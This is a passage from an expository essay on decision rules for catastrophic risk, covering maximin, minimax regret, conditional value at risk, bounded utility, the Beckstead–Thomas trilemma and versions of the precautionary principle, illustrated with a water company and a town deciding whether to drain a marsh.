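Minimax regret now agrees with maximin because the harmful state determines both comparisons. In that state, an option's regret is its loss minus 80, and subtracting the same number from every loss doesn't change their order. In the original table the safe state mattered too, because Hold's regret of 80 in the safe state was larger than Pilot's regret of 20 in the harmful state. As the harm grows, minimax regret switches to Hold once Pilot's loss in the harmful state exceeds 160. The average of the worst 1 per cent switches at about 392, and expected loss at about 39,000. For losses between 160 and about 39,000, the choice therefore depends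 on the rule.

Both maximin and minimax regret can fail to distinguish between options if every option has an unlimited possible loss. Suppose the new process, even in a pilot, might release a poison that spreads without limit, while the old one might let through an infection that does the same. Every option then has an infinite worst loss, so maximin ranks them all equal. Each can also turn out worse than an alternative by an unlimited amount, so every maximum regret is infinite as well. Minimax regret still works if the unlimited losses occur together. If one option always costs £1 more than another, its regret is always £1, and the rule picks the cheaper option even though both have unlimited possible losses.

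### Maximin and the use of evidence

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores probability. The company would hold back the process even if the chance of harm were one in a trillion. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) adds that the rule ignores the results of trials. Manski traces the complaint to *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, where Savage (1951) called the rule "ultrapessimistic".

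Maximin can rule out the use of helpful evidence. Suppose a free test always passes a safe process and catches a harmful one 99 per cent of the time. The company could launch if the process passes and hold otherwise. If the process is harmful, this policy has an expected loss of 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 89.2. Holding without a test loses only 80, so maximin rules out the test. It would also rule out a test that misses only one harmful process in a million, because the expected loss if the process is harmful would still be slightly above 80. Under minimax regret, the company would use the original test, because the policy's maximum regret is only 9.2.

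A defender of maximin can reply that probabilities need justification too. Manski explains that Abraham Wald studied the criterion in 1950 out of concern about how to specify a prior. The reply is strongest when an opponent chooses the state of the world, because a low past frequency of attacks doesn't protect against someone who waits for the most damaging moment.

Maxmin expected utility is a less extreme version for people who can limit the probability to a range. It compares each option's expected loss under the least favourable probability in that range. If the chance of harm lies between 0.0005 and 0.01, these losses are 10 for Launch, 3 for Pilot and 80 for Hold, so the company runs the pilot. This version uses evidence that narrows the range, but somebody still has to justify the range.

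### Minimax regret and the list of options

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not reverse a choice between two others. Suppose the water company could also build a second plant, with a loss of 300 if the new process is safe but only 10 if it is harmful. The best loss in the harmful state is now 10 instead of 80, so Pilot's maximum regret rises from 20 to 90, while Hold's stays at 80 and the second plant's is 300. The company therefore switches from Pilot to Hold, even though it won't build the second plant.

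Suppose instead that the company could introduce the process in every city at once, gaining 1,000 if it is safe and losing 5,000 if it is harmful. If the process is safe, every original option now falls far short of that gain. The maximum regrets are 1,000 for Launch, 1,002 for Pilot, 1,080 for Hold and 4,920 for the national scheme, so minimax regret selects Launch. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that adding an option with suitable costs can make minimax regret select any existing option that is cheapest in some state. A manager who wants a particular result could therefore influence the decision by proposing an option that the company will reject.

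Removing an option can also change how a regret minimiser ranks the others. In *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent among three of her four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. No fixed ranking of the actions fits both sets of preferences, whereas maxmin expected utility always gives a fixed ranking.

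Manski replies that what matters is avoiding dominated options, and that obeying the independence principle is not a virtue in itself. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. When several options minimise maximum regret, at least one of them is generally undominated.

Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker principle. Adding an option that isn't strictly best in any state can't change the choice among the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) takes this principle from work by Jörg Stoye and builds a version of minimax regret on it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that the principle rules out the decoy effect, in which a plainly inferior option makes a similar one look more attractive. The second plant affects the choice because it would be the best option in the harmful state, so it shows how much of the harm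 the company could avoid.

This is a good reply if all the options are genuine. It doesn't protect against invented ones, so the company should decide which options it could carry out before calculating regrets. Regret guarantees for learning also depend on a list of experts, called the comparison class. But adding one expert to a list of ten raises Hedge's regret limit over 1,000 rounds only from 34 to 35, while adding one option can change which option Savage's rule picks.

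### Conditional value at risk

Financial firms often measure risk by value at risk, the smallest amount that losses have a stated probability of not exceeding. At 99 per cent, Launch has a value at risk of zero, because it loses nothing 99.8 per cent of the time. It would still be zero whether the harmful loss were £1 million or £1 billion. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proposed choosing investments by conditional value at risk instead, which depends on the size of the largest losses.

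For a table with only two states, the definition needs some care. If one averaged every loss at or above the value at risk, Launch would score 2.0, because its value at risk is zero and all its losses are at least zero. The average would include the whole distribution, not the worst 1 per cent. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers losses that come in separate lumps like these. One can also calculate the measure by choosing the level v that minimises

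v + (average amount by which losses exceed v)/s,

where s is the share of worst cases and outcomes below v count as zero excess. For Pilot, the best level is v = 2. Losses exceed it by an average of 0.002 × 98 = 0.196, and dividing by 0.01 and adding 2 gives 21.6 again.

The share s determines how cautious the rule is. If s is 100 per cent, the rule minimises expected loss. If s is 0.2 per cent or less, only the harmful state counts and the rule agrees with maximin. In the original table, the rule selects Pilot for any share between about 0.25 and 90 per cent, so the company doesn't need a very precise justification for using 1 per cent.

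The rule works only if the average loss in the tail is finite. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1, the average of the worst 1 per cent is about 65 if the tail exponent is 1.5, about 1,700 if it is 1.05, and infinite if it is 1. If every option has an infinite tail average, the rule can't rank them. Even when the exponents are above 1, a small error in estimating one can reverse the ranking.

Minimising expected loss has the same problem. If losses have a lower bound, conditional value at risk (here, the average of the worst 1 per cent of losses) is infinite exactly when expected loss is. It therefore needs no stronger assumption about the tail than expected loss does, but it is harder to estimate because only ten of every 1,000 observations belong to the worst 1 per cent.

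### Caps on probability

A cap on the chance of exceeding a given loss works even when the average loss is infinite, because that chance is always between 0 and 1. But exceeding the loss limit by a pound counts the same as exceeding it by a billion. A cap can also rule out every option. If the company allows no more than a 0.1 per cent chance of losing over 50, Launch and Pilot fail because of the harmful state, and Hold fails because it always loses 80.

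One remedy is to use several caps, with stricter limits on larger losses. The company might allow a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 500, but only a 0.01 per cent chance of losing more than 100,000. Launch then passes in the original table and fails when the harm is 1,000 times larger. But the caps again treat all losses above the highest level alike, so the company has to decide how large a loss must be before any further increase stops counting.

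Someone also has to decide what the cap applies to, because limiting each risk doesn't limit the total. Ten independent projects that each have a 0.9 per cent chance of an excessive loss all fall under a 1 per cent cap, but the chance of at least one such loss is 8.6 per cent.

### Limiting utility

Another approach still uses expected value but sets a lower limit on utility, a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome. Every harmful gamble then has a finite expected utility, even if its expected loss in pounds is infinite.

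A formal argument for such a limit starts from the seven axioms for rational preference that Savage gave in 1954. He proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* puts the seventh axiom in plain terms: an act preferred to every possible consequence of a second act is preferred to the second act itself. The corresponding condition for harms is that if every possible consequence of one act is better than a second act, the first act is at least as good as the second.

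This condition conflicts with unlimited losses. Let G be the St Petersburg game with losses in place of winnings, measured in utility. Every possible loss in G is finite, but the expected loss is infinite. Let H be a gamble that imposes a fresh copy of G if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. H also has an infinite expected loss, so every possible result of G is better than H. By the seventh axiom, G is at least as good as H. But H is clearly better than G, because it is just as bad if the coin lands heads and involves no loss otherwise. Someone who accepts all of Savage's axioms must therefore reject unlimited losses. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that any utility function meeting the conditions of his expected-utility theorem is bounded above and below.

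The idea that utility must be bounded goes back to Karl Menger in 1934. Bernoulli had tried to solve the St Petersburg problem by treating utility as the logarithm of wealth. Menger replied that if the prizes grow quickly enough, the expected gain in utility is still infinite, yet no normal person would stake a fortune on such a game. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) disputes this last claim, because a player who pays less than their whole wealth may be sure of a significant gain.

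*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises Robert Aumann's argument about unbounded utility. If utility had no upper limit, then for any chance of success, however small, some prize would be good enough that a person would give up a long and happy life for that chance, even if failure meant death. Similarly, if utility had no lower limit, a person would accept a miserable life for certain to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of something sufficiently worse.

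Bounding utility can therefore remove infinite expectations, but the choice may then depend mainly on where the limit is set, as Weitzman's result depended on his floor under consumption. Suppose the water company counts any loss above 10,000 as 10,000. In the table with larger harms, the expected losses become 20 for Launch, 22 for Pilot and 80 for Hold, so the company launches. With a limit above 40,000, it holds. A smoother limit, under which larger losses always count for slightly more, leads to similar results.

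A limit on utility also caps losses, as regret theorems require, but this may not help much. If the largest possible loss in a round is the destruction of a city, the Hedge bound for ten experts and 1,000 rounds allows total regret equivalent to the destruction of 34 cities.

### The trilemma of Beckstead and Thomas

In one thought experiment, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.998, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks attractive. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

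*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses this story to prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features.

- A *timid* theory sometimes allows a person to refuse any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in the chance of winning it.
- A *reckless* theory always prefers some large enough prize, at any chance above zero, to any fixed benefit for certain.
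- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's offers. If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slightly lower probability, so a chain of gambles, each better than the last, can reach any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble in the chain is better than the original certainty, which makes the theory reckless.

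Beckstead and Thomas describe the same trilemma for harms. Most people would choose one year of suffering for certain over a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, and would judge each further step the same way. If "better than" is transitive, they must also prefer one year of suffering for certain to a tiny chance of immense suffering. Beckstead and Thomas call this "negative recklessness", although a person who chose this way would look extremely cautious. A negatively reckless water company would choose Hold over Launch at any probability of harm above zero, provided the harm was large enough.

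For someone who maximises expected value, timidity about harms means a limit to how bad things can be. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, because another year of a bad life doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of misery is already close to the worst possible. Then a person facing a coin toss might accept 10⁸⁰ years of misery instead of 10¹⁰ if it lands heads, in return for one second less of misery if it lands tails.

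Timidity has odd consequences for rescues too. Imagine a mechanism that has a one-in-ten chance of activating, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. A second mechanism is just as likely to activate, but when it does, it saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 the rest of the time. The second seems much better. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one life from the smaller. After 1,000 steps in all, the mechanism has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves no one. If every step is an improvement, the last mechanism is better than the first, but a timid theory may deny this.

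A limit on total value can also make distant events affect a decision. If the universe already contained nearly as much suffering as the theory could count, preventing an epidemic here would have almost no value, even if all that suffering had happened in another galaxy. A defender of the limit could count only the harm a decision causes. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that it can seem just as strange for a choice to depend heavily on nearby harms it can't affect.

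The non-transitive option is to accept every trade as an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which avoids these problems. The best-known objection is that a trader could exploit anyone who takes this option. They might make all 50,000 trades, then pay to get the original ticket back and start again. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think it reasonable to take the idea more seriously, because their arguments raise new difficulties only for timidity and recklessness.

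### Ignoring tiny probabilities

People ignore some risks every day, and a decision rule could let them do so however large the possible harm. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that very small probabilities should count as zero, an idea philosophers now call Nicolausian discounting. Its main attraction, mentioned in a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, is that it protects people from Pascal's mugging. In this scenario, a stranger demands a wallet and promises in return a reward that is very unlikely but large enough to dominate any calculation of expected value.

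The simplest version depends on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose the company ignores probabilities below 1 per cent and faces a 5 per cent chance of an accident. If it divides the accident into ten kinds, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent, it can ignore all of them. With a fine enough description, every possible outcome has a probability below the threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas repair this with tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes and ignores a fixed share at each end, except to break ties. An accident then occupies the same share of the ranking whether it is described as one outcome or as ten equally bad ones. But the decision still depends on how large the ignored share is. In the table with larger harms, if the company ignores the worst and best 0.1 per cent of cases, half of the harmful state's probability still counts, and the company holds. If it ignores 0.3 per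 cent at each end, it launches, even if the harm is a billion times larger.

The rule is also dangerous if people apply it to one decision at a time. A company that makes 1,000 independent launches, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of harm, has an 86 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. Its managers could treat all 1,000 launches as a single policy, which makes the risk too large to ignore. But then whether one launch is reasonable depends on how many others they include in the policy.

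### The case for and against recklessness

Someone who rejects a limit on utility and refuses to ignore tiny probabilities can accept recklessness. Many moral theories lend some support to this position. Utilitarianism, for example, counts an improvement to a million lives as a million times better than the same improvement to one, so value has no limit. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people's intuitions about enormous numbers may be unreliable. In real cases, tiny probabilities also make people doubt their evidence or suspect deception, and these doubts could make a reckless choice look worse than it would be in a clearly specified case.

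Recklessness about harms is close to what Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls fanaticism, the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. It implies that a tiny chance of an infinite harm is worse than any finite harm that is certain to happen. People with this attitude might spend almost everything they have on lowering an already tiny probability of infinite harm, and could stop only if they became certain that the harm was impossible.

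Beckstead and Thomas think the effects might be less dramatic in practice. A flourishing civilisation would be better placed to deal with infinite possibilities as well as finite ones, so the same actions might help with both. They still find the reasons strange, because the main reason to prevent climate change could be that doing so affects the chance of achieving something infinite.

Even a person who thinks recklessness is probably wrong may find it hard to avoid. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is right and combines the theories using an expected-utility rule. Under certain assumptions, the person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions. If one of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum, however small that function's weight. With a weight of one in a million, a disaster only has to be a million times larger to have the same influence.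 The person could avoid this by following only the theory they find most credible, but they would then be ignoring all the others.

### Christiano's impossibility results

In the LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that unbounded utilities can make preferences inconsistent even without a formula for expected utility. His proof uses goods, but it works the same way for harms. The version for harms uses a lottery over a series of harms h₁, h₂, h₄ and so on, each more than twice as bad as the one before.

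| Outcome | Probability | Replace it with an even chance of |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 1/2 | no harm or h₁ |
| h₁ | 1/4 | no harm or h₂ |
| h₂ | 1/8 | no harm or h₄ |
| h₄ | 1/16 | no harm or h₈ |

The table continues forever. Every replacement is worse than what it replaces, because each harm is more than twice as bad as the last. If every part of a lottery is made worse, the whole lottery should be worse too. But when we add up the new probabilities, no harm has a probability of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, h₁ has 1/4, h₂ has 1/8, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in the old lottery, so the lottery would have to be worse than itself.

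A stronger result applies when there is no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of a gain of 1, a 1/4 chance of a loss of 3, a 1/8 chance of a gain of 9, a 1/16 chance of a loss of 27, and so on. If we group each gain with the next loss, every pair is bad on average, starting with 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. But if we set the first gain aside and group each loss with the next gain, every pair is good on average, starting with −0.75 + 1.125 = 0.375. The lottery therefore seems both worse and better than getting nothing. This contradiction requires only the principle that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some fixed outcome is also better than that outcome, and the same principle for worse lotteries.

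Christiano thinks the easiest response is to reject unlimited utilities. He acknowledges that someone may simply have such preferences, and a proof that they are inconvenient doesn't show which of them to change. Another response is to treat all infinitely good lotteries as impossible to compare. Christiano finds this unsatisfying because a person with an infinite expectation would then have no reason to want an extra dollar in every possible world. One commenter asks why anyone with infinite expected wealth should care about a dollar. Christiano finds ignoring small probabilities much less appealing than limiting utility. For people committed to unlimited utilities in both directions, he suggests the more drastic change of no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

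Several commenters would instead accept unlimited utilities but restrict the lotteries, so that extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for every expectation to be finite. The simplest restriction allows only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, perhaps because the reachable universe can contain only a finite amount of information. Christiano doubts that this keeps the spirit of unlimited utility. He asks how it would apply to his parents, whose choices in raising him affected every decision he might later face. If there are infinitely many such decisions, his parents faced infinitely many possible outcomes.

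A weaker restriction would allow infinitely many outcomes but require their probabilities to fall quickly enough for expected utility to converge. One commenter argues that an agent cannot meet this requirement if it gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis and has an unbounded, computable utility function. Simple programs can describe gambles like the St Petersburg game, so the agent gives such gambles positive probability and its expected utility diverges. An agent like AIXI would therefore need either a bounded utility function or a different prior.

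A prior that penalises extreme outcomes would solve the formal problem while adding surprisingly little regret. Suppose each hypothesis that predicts a possible loss of up to L gets a prior weight of about 1/L², with L doubling from one hypothesis to the next. The expected loss is finite and stays finite after any evidence with positive prior probability. The mixture's regret against the hypothesis with L equal to a billion is at most about 41 nats.

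Giving a hypothesis less weight because it predicts a larger loss requires a justification. Christiano thinks such a penalty may suit claims that one person's decision will have an immense effect, but not claims about the value of whole universes. The penalty also makes the learner slow to recognise a real danger. If a hypothesis that predicts a loss of L has a prior weight of 1/L², a possible loss of a billion adds only a billionth to the expected loss, so without strong evidence the learner would do almost nothing to prevent it.

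## Precaution and keeping options open

The water company had to choose with only the evidence it had. If it could find out whether its process was harmful before committing to it, the rules would disagree much less. Economists have worked out how much such a chance to learn is worth when a decision can't be reversed. Governments have adopted the precautionary principle, a less exact form of caution, in treaties and environmental laws.

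### The value of waiting

Suppose a town can drain a marsh for farmland, and nobody could restore the marsh afterwards. There is a probability of 0.6 that the marsh does nothing to protect the town from floods, in which case draining it gains £10 million. Otherwise the marsh does protect the town, and draining it loses £12 million. In millions of pounds, draining now has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.

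Leaving the marsh alone is worth zero, so draining looks like the better choice.

The town could instead spend a year on a survey that reveals what the marsh does. The survey and the delay together cost 1. The town would then drain the marsh only if doing so were harmless, so waiting has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

The idea goes back to two articles. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental damage calls for more caution when the damage is irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that even planners who are indifferent to risk make irreversible decisions too often if they replace uncertain quantities with their averages. His example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. In the marsh example, a planner who looks only at the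 average of 1.2 drains the marsh immediately and gives up 3.8.

Economists use the term "option value" for two different quantities, which Traeger (2014), *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes. Quasi-option value, the term that grew out of the 1974 articles, is the value of learning for someone who waits. Here it is 4.8, because waiting is worth 5 with the survey and 0.2 without it. The option value used in investment theory is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 3.8. Under a rule in Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, an investor commits only when the loss from delay exceeds the expected value of the information it brings. That rule also favors waiting, since the loss from delay is 1 and the information is worth 4.8.

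### Waiting when the loss has no ceiling

The possible loss doesn't appear in the calculation for waiting, because a town that waits never drains a marsh that protects it.

| Possible loss (£ million) | Value of draining now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 120 | −42 | 5 |
| 12,000 | −4,794 | 5 |

Waiting also limits regret. If the marsh is useless, the town gains 9 instead of the 10 it could have had by draining at once. If the marsh protects the town, the town loses 1 instead of nothing. Its regret is 1 in both cases, however large the possible loss. The L/2 argument doesn't apply, because the town can find out which option is better before it chooses.

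This result depends on three conditions.

1. *Waiting must teach something.* If only draining the marsh would reveal what it does, waiting is worth 0.2 and the town should drain now. Even a good survey may not be enough. Suppose it fails to identify one protective marsh in 100. Following its advice is then worth 5 − 0.004L, where L is the possible loss. This is 4.95 if L is 12, but −43 if L is 12,000, and in that case the town should leave the marsh alone whatever the survey finds. The largest expected regret from following the survey is 1 + 0.01L, which again has no limit.

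2. *Waiting must be safe.* Suppose the marsh breeds mosquitoes, and a year's delay brings a 1 per cent chance of a malaria epidemic that costs 12,000. Waiting is then worth at most 5 − 120 = −115.

3. *Waiting must leave the act available.* If the farmers who want the land might go elsewhere, the town could wait and then have nobody to drain the marsh for. With the original loss of 12, waiting is still better than draining now as long as the chance of keeping the farmers is above about 37 per cent.

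Arrow and Fisher, like Henry, considered cases where the choice is all-or-nothing or the benefits are proportional to the amount of development. When people can choose how much to develop and the benefits aren't proportional to that amount, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but that it fails if people strongly resist shifting consumption from one period to another.

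A bigger difficulty is that a precaution can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of money spent on a fishing fleet, which its owners can't easily convert to another use. A power station built to reduce emissions is similarly hard to convert. Suppose a country can cut its emissions now at a cost of 3, or wait ten years to learn whether warming will be severe. If it is, by then it will be too late to prevent a loss of 50. If severe warming has a probability of 0.2, waiting loses 10 on average, so the country should act now. If the probability is 0.05, waiting loses only 2.5 on average, so it should wait. But if the possible loss is 50,000, acting now is better at any probability above 6 in 100,000.

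In the marsh example, the extreme loss came from acting, whereas here it comes from waiting. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Cass Sunstein (2008) calls the appropriate policy in such cases "act, then learn" instead of "wait and learn". He also notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since someone who plays tennis this afternoon will never get the afternoon back. People who worry about irreversible harm usually mean something narrower. They may want to keep their options open, or they may think that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from a loss of money. Only the first concern leads to a figure for how much to pay.

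### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only precaution

The precautionary principle has many versions. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) orders them from weak ones that nobody could reasonably reject to strong ones that would transform regulation. Sunstein later defended a version that applies only to catastrophes.

| Version | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Serious or irreversible damage is possible but unproven | Don't treat the lack of proof as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection |
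| Strong | There is any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment | Regulate, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high |
| Catastrophe-only | A catastrophe is possible | Take special precautions against the worst case |

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. Scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 wrote a stronger version that applies to any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A European conference on the protection of the seas endorsed an even stronger version, under which a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if its worst case is sufficiently serious.

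The weak version allows the town to build a cheap flood bank before anyone knows what the marsh does, but it doesn't settle whether to drain the marsh. Under the strong version, the town may not drain the marsh until somebody shows that draining it is safe. The catastrophe-only version applies only if a flood would be catastrophic, and a loss of £12 million probably wouldn't be.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) accordingly treats irreversibility and catastrophe separately. Sunstein thinks regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm later when they know little about it, and should take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) adds that politicians may delay a precaution too long when they would have to pay for it now but its benefits would arrive only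 in the distant future.

### Repeated chances of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter catastrophe-only version of the precautionary principle in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They apply it only to harm that could spread through a whole system and end in "ruin", such as human extinction. In those cases, they think no benefit can justify the risk.

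Taleb and colleagues mainly argue that small risks accumulate. Taking a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin once seems reasonable, but the same reasoning would justify taking it again, and someone who keeps taking it will almost certainly be ruined eventually. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

The arithmetic is correct if each exposure brings a new and equal chance of ruin. The table compares this with two other cases.

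| Number of exposures | New 1 in 10,000 risk each time | Risk halves each time | One unknown fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

If people learn enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, the total risk never exceeds 0.02 per cent. Learners whose payoffs multiply had to keep their total risk finite in the same way.

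The last column describes uncertainty about a fixed fact. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new crop is deadly to all life, and otherwise it is harmless. Planting it 100,000 times can't raise the probability of ruin above 1 in 10,000, because every planting depends on the same fact. If a deadly crop would do its damage at once, a single harmless season would show that the crop was safe.

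So the argument is stronger against a policy of accepting every new technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin than against the continued use of one technology. Each new invention may bring a separate risk, and its developers can always describe that risk as a one-off. But a society that accepts the first such risk can still limit the total. If it accepted a 1 per cent chance of ruin overall, it could take about 100 such risks and then stop.

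The argument also works only if there is a safe alternative. Suppose a civilisation already has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin every year. A new technology would halve that risk, but introducing it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin. Over 100 years, the chance of ruin is 9.5 per cent without the technology and 4.9 per cent with it, so refusing every avoidable risk of ruin would make ruin more likely.

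Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on repetition. They count the harm of ruin as infinite because ruin lasts forever, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. But if every option has some chance of causing ruin, all the options have infinite expected harm and the argument can't rank them. The harm may also be finite. A civilisation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin every year can expect to last about another 1,000 years, so destroying it today would take away about 1,000 years on average.

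Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero so that precaution doesn't forbid everything. They argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end life. This is sensible, but it means ignoring some tiny probabilities of infinite harm, so the argument from infinity can't be enough by itself. The Earth's record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if all life had ended, nobody would be here to examine it.

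Their point about scepticism is more persuasive. More uncertainty can make an extreme result more likely, though people sometimes cite doubts about a climate model as a reason to do less. Suppose ruin follows if some quantity rises five standard deviations above its forecast. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, the probability is about 3 in 10 million. If the real spread is 50% larger than the model assumes, the probability is about 4 in 10,000, or 1,500 times higher. But doubts about a precaution matter in the same way if it could itself cause ruin.

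### Risks on every side

This problem is the basis of Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle. He argues that regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids both and leads to no decision. If the marsh might protect the town from floods but might also spread malaria, the principle forbids the town to drain it or to leave it alone.

His examples come from real policy. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but keep useful drugs from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal. A proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives, which is at least $1.8 million per life on the highest estimate and $40 million on the lowest. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that some water companies would close because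 of the cost, and that their customers would dig private wells with even more arsenic in them.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay more attention to losses than to benefits they might miss, and they tend to trust nature more than new technology. They also worry more about hazards that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less memorable ones, such as heat waves.

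Taleb and colleagues reply that a narrow precautionary principle doesn't cause paralysis. A person who crosses the road risks one life, and the harm from an accident doesn't spread. They would leave vaccines and small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and apply the principle to genetically modified crops because these can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. They also recommend barriers that keep failures local, so that people can experiment without endangering the whole system.

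This answers the objection when only one option could cause ruin. Whether it does so for genetically modified crops depends on whether they could cause ruin and on what would happen without them. Sunstein mentions "golden rice", a crop that might improve health in poor countries. Taleb and colleagues answer that people there could get vitamins in other ways and that hunger results mainly from bad policies. If they are right, refusing the crop would do little harm. But their claim is about nutrition and economics, so an argument about probability can't establish it.

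### Safe alternatives and small sacrifices

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that the precautionary principle should apply only when caution requires little sacrifice. As Steel summarises the proposal in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, one should follow maximin if nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe, it requires very little sacrifice, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Gardiner also requires the possible catastrophe to be realistic.

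In Gardiner's illustration, one option leads to either winning $100 or getting shot, and the other leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, almost anyone would choose the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50.

Steel objects that this case is too easy. Several rules that usually conflict with maximin give the same answer here. Minimax regret, for example, also leads to the slap on the wrist, because missing $50 is a much smaller loss than being shot. The case therefore doesn't show which rule to follow when precautions are expensive, as they usually are in disputes about policy. Gardiner thinks that climate change meets his conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. But a manageable cost may still be large, especially for people who can barely afford energy. *There is no core to precaution*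 (2009) rejects Gardiner's approach altogether. It claims that a handful of cautious practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his single rule.

Steel answers Sunstein by testing a precaution against the same standard that justified it, a requirement he calls consistency. If several precautions pass, the cheapest is best, a requirement he calls efficiency. He thinks simpler replies to Sunstein fail. One is to ignore risks with too little evidence, but the evidence that a precaution is harmful may be just as good as the evidence for the original danger. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, such as infection when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics, but this gives the surgeon no good reason to ignore the possibility that bacteria will become resistant.

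The marsh shows how Steel's test works. Suppose the town forbids anything that, according to some scientific evidence, could kill more than 100 people. Draining the marsh might cause a flood that kills 500, while leaving it might lead to 20 deaths from malaria. The rule forbids draining the marsh but not leaving it alone, so a ban on draining is consistent with the rule. If malaria could also kill 500 people, the ban would fail the test because the rule would forbid leaving the marsh alone too. The town would then have to look for another precaution, such as keeping the marsh and controlling the mosquitoes.

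This removes the contradiction that Sunstein identified, but the result depends on the threshold. If the rule applied to anything that could kill more than ten people, the ban would fail even if malaria could kill just 20. Steel allows people to adjust the standards of harm and evidence to the circumstances, so they still have to justify the standards they choose. If every option could cause a catastrophe of the same size, and the evidence for each is similar, no adjustment will give the town a reason to choose one over another. It then needs some way of comparing the risks.

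### When nobody knows the probabilities

Scholars still dispute how often regulators face the conditions that Gardiner describes. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Milton Friedman, following Savage, rejected the distinction, arguing that people's choices always reveal some probability. But when someone is forced to bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with unknown contents, their choice shows how they are willing to bet and gives no evidence about what is in the urn.

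The common objection that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk is much weaker if nobody can give a probability at all. But such complete ignorance is probably rare, and regulators can often give at least a range of probabilities.

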